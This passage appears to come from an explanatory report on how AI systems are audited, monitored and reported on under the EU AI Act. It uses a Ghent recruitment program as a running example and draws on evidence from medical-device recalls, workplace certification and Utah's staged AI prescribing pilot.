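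Kuch and Kirmes, two of the same researchers, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, while the testing tools are still being developed. This is a practical reason to start with procedures.

### What an auditor samples

Auditors can't read everything, so they usually pick some records and follow them through the company. Suppose the Ghent firm invites an auditor voluntarily. The auditor might choose ten of the year's 60 changes to the program and check who approved each one, which tests staff ran first, whether the results met the pass mark, and whether the version in the test report matches the version on sale. The auditor might then pick a few complaints, check whether anyone investigated them, and interview staff to find out whether they know the procedure in the manual.

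An audit, too, examines only a sample. If staff skipped the tests for five of the 60 changes, an auditor who picks ten changes at random has a 39% chance of missing all five. Finding even one of them is informative, though, because it may reveal a habit that affects every future version.

The auditor may have less documentation to review at the company in Ghent than at a large company, because the European Union's July amendment lets all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies meet parts of the quality management system requirement in a simplified way.

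### What a monitoring plan records

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act, as amended, requires every provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets Articles 8 to 15. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

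The provider sets this out in a post-market monitoring plan, which belongs to the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III requirements apply. The original Act provided for a binding template, but the amendment made it voluntary so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their organisation. The Ghent firm's plan might look like this, with invented limits:

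| What the firm records | How often | What triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting rates by sex and age | Monthly | One group's rate falls below 80% of another's |
| Types of CV received | Weekly | The mix differs clearly from the training data |
| 100 random rejections, marked again by recruiters | Monthly | More than three were wrong |
| Complaints from applicants and employers | On arrival | Any credible report of discrimination |
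| Updates to the separate AI tool that extracts text from CVs | Each update | Any change in scores on a fixed set of CVs |

Most of this information has to come from employers. To compare ethnic groups, the firm also needs sensitive data. Article 4a of the amended Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data won't do. They must also follow strict safeguards, including deleting the data once they have corrected the bias.

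Article 72 does not oblige police forces to give providers sensitive operational data. A provider of face recognition for the police may therefore learn least about how its system performs in cases where a false match could lead to an arrest.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, whether the provider goes on selling the system or a customer keeps using it. Monthly retraining does not require a new assessment if the Ghent firm's first one covered it. The firm would need a new assessment if it sold the same program to help employers choose whom to dismiss, because that would change the program's intended purpose.

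An employer that substantially modifies an AI system becomes its provider. The original provider must then give the employer the necessary documentation, information about known failures, and technical access for testing.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment only for changes to the system itself. If photographed CVs rise from 1% to 20% of applications, the program may start to fail far more often even though nobody has modified it. No new assessment is required in that case, so the monitoring plan has to catch the problem.

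### How providers report serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that these include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights also count. Deadlines range from two to 15 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A provider has ten days after a death. It must investigate the incident, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

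Providers supervised by the AI Office report incidents to that office, which then informs the national authority. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so presumably nobody has to report under it before then.

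The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Reporting can do this only if providers recognise serious incidents as serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's threshold as vague and questions whether people will interpret it uniformly. A death is easy to classify, but it is much harder to say when a gap in shortlisting rates becomes a breach of discrimination law, and the firm that would have to report the breach judges this first.

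### Continuous assessment

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes a way to automate much of this work. ETSI is one of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises, along with CEN and CENELEC. The AI Act does not require this method, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The provider first lists the requirements that apply and turns each into a metric with a threshold. The people who rely on the results review this specification, and review it again after significant changes. Software then collects logs and other data from the running system, compares the measurements with the thresholds and issues a report. This cycle can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as a drop in performance. If the system fails a check, the next cycle shows whether the repair worked.

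One of ETSI's worked examples concerns software that predicts an online shop's sales. Its inputs may drift away from the training data as customers' habits change. Every day, the provider measures the drift with the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the share of the training data in category *i* and *aᵢ* the share of current data. By a common rule, a value below 0.1 means that the data are stable and a value above 0.25 means major drift. The provider in the example set its limit at 0.20. On 7 August the index stood at 0.27, after three consecutive days above the limit. The report changed the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and set a deadline of 15 August for retraining the model on recent data and updating the way it scales its inputs. Neither step takes the software out of use in the meantime.

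For the recruitment program, a rise in photographed CVs from 1% to 20% would give an index of 0.61, which is a clear alarm. A rise from 1% to 5% would give only 0.07, which counts as stable. Yet five times as many applicants would depend on the part of the program that the firm had tested least. A single index for all applicants can therefore miss a change that matters a great deal to a small group.

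ETSI's other example is a customer support assistant that must not reveal personal data. It passes with a leak rate of 0.3% because its engineers had set 0.5% as the highest acceptable rate. At 0.3%, 100,000 outputs would include 300 leaks. Continuous assessment repeats a test often, but it does not correct a poorly chosen metric or a lenient threshold.

ETSI also envisages a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as data arrive. The provider would still supply the data, so the body would need a way to check that they were genuine. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried continuous assessment on a system that answers questions about medical images. Their proof of concept is evidence that the method can work technically, but it could not show whether the method reduces harm to patients.

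### Utah's gradual approach

Once the Ghent firm has completed its AI Act assessment, it can immediately sell to every employer in the EU. Utah is trying something more gradual with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

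In the first stage, the physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. If the AI makes no mistakes with the first 100 patients, its error rate for similar patients is below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a mistake, it would be below 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every mistake, which becomes less likely if approving prescriptions becomes routine.

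The pilot began only on 5 October 2026, and acne creams are a fairly safe place to start, but the design would suit other systems. The Ghent firm could have recruiters check every rejection for its first employer, then only a sample, and return to full checks after a major update. The AI Act allows this but does not require it.

### Evidence from recalls and certified workplaces

Medical devices offer some evidence on whether monitoring catches faults that earlier checks missed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

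Advocates of auditing can fairly cite this as evidence that monitoring finds serious faults in products that have passed a regulator's review. But US law also requires device makers to run a quality system, so these faults got past the makers' procedures too. The study also can't show how many of the other 890 devices had faults that nobody had noticed.

Research on management-system certification gives mixed but fairly encouraging results. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian firms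 that adopted the general quality standard ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters grew faster and were more likely to survive, but the study found no evidence that their injury costs changed.

A management system thus seems most likely to improve what it is designed to manage. This counts in favour of EN 18286, the new European standard, if auditors use it to look for harm to applicants and not just to check that files are complete. The standard is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

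There is also good evidence for outside inspections. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. This supports the complaint of Jacobs and colleagues about Annex VI, although a missing guard rail is easier for an inspector to see than a biased score.

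### What audits and monitoring miss

A firm can follow a good procedure and still produce a bad product. If the Ghent firm's manual allows 200 mismatches in 2,000 pairs of CVs, staff can follow it perfectly and release a program that penalises foreign names. An auditor who questions that limit needs something to compare it with, and shared tests are one of the few sources for that comparison.

Monitoring usually finds harm only after it has happened. Suppose an update raises the share of the program's rejections that are wrong from 1% to 3%. Under the plan above, recruiters mark 100 rejections again each month and investigate if more than three were wrong. The chance that this leads to an investigation is only 35% in any one month, so on average it takes almost three months. If the program rejects 5,000 people a month, by then it will have wrongly rejected about 280 more applicants than it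 would have without the update. A larger sample would shorten the delay but could not help the first people affected.

Many harms also go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions never reached the reporting systems. Reports about AI may also contain too little information. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and could not tell in 148 of them whether the AI had played any part. Rejected job applicants are probably even less likely than patients to report a mistake.

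Tests can fill some of these gaps. They can expose a fault before it affects any applicant, and they can create situations that seldom occur in use, such as a crowd at a stadium under failing floodlights. They can also isolate the effect of an applicant's name by using paired CVs that differ in nothing else. Live data rarely allow this, because real applicants almost always differ in other ways too, so a gap between groups in an employer's records may have several explanations.

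The firm can keep using such tests after the sale, for example by running the same 2,000 pairs through the program every week at almost no cost. Because the CVs stay the same, a jump from eight mismatches to 60 could not come from a change in the applicants. The firm would know to check its latest update or the update to the tool that extracts the text.
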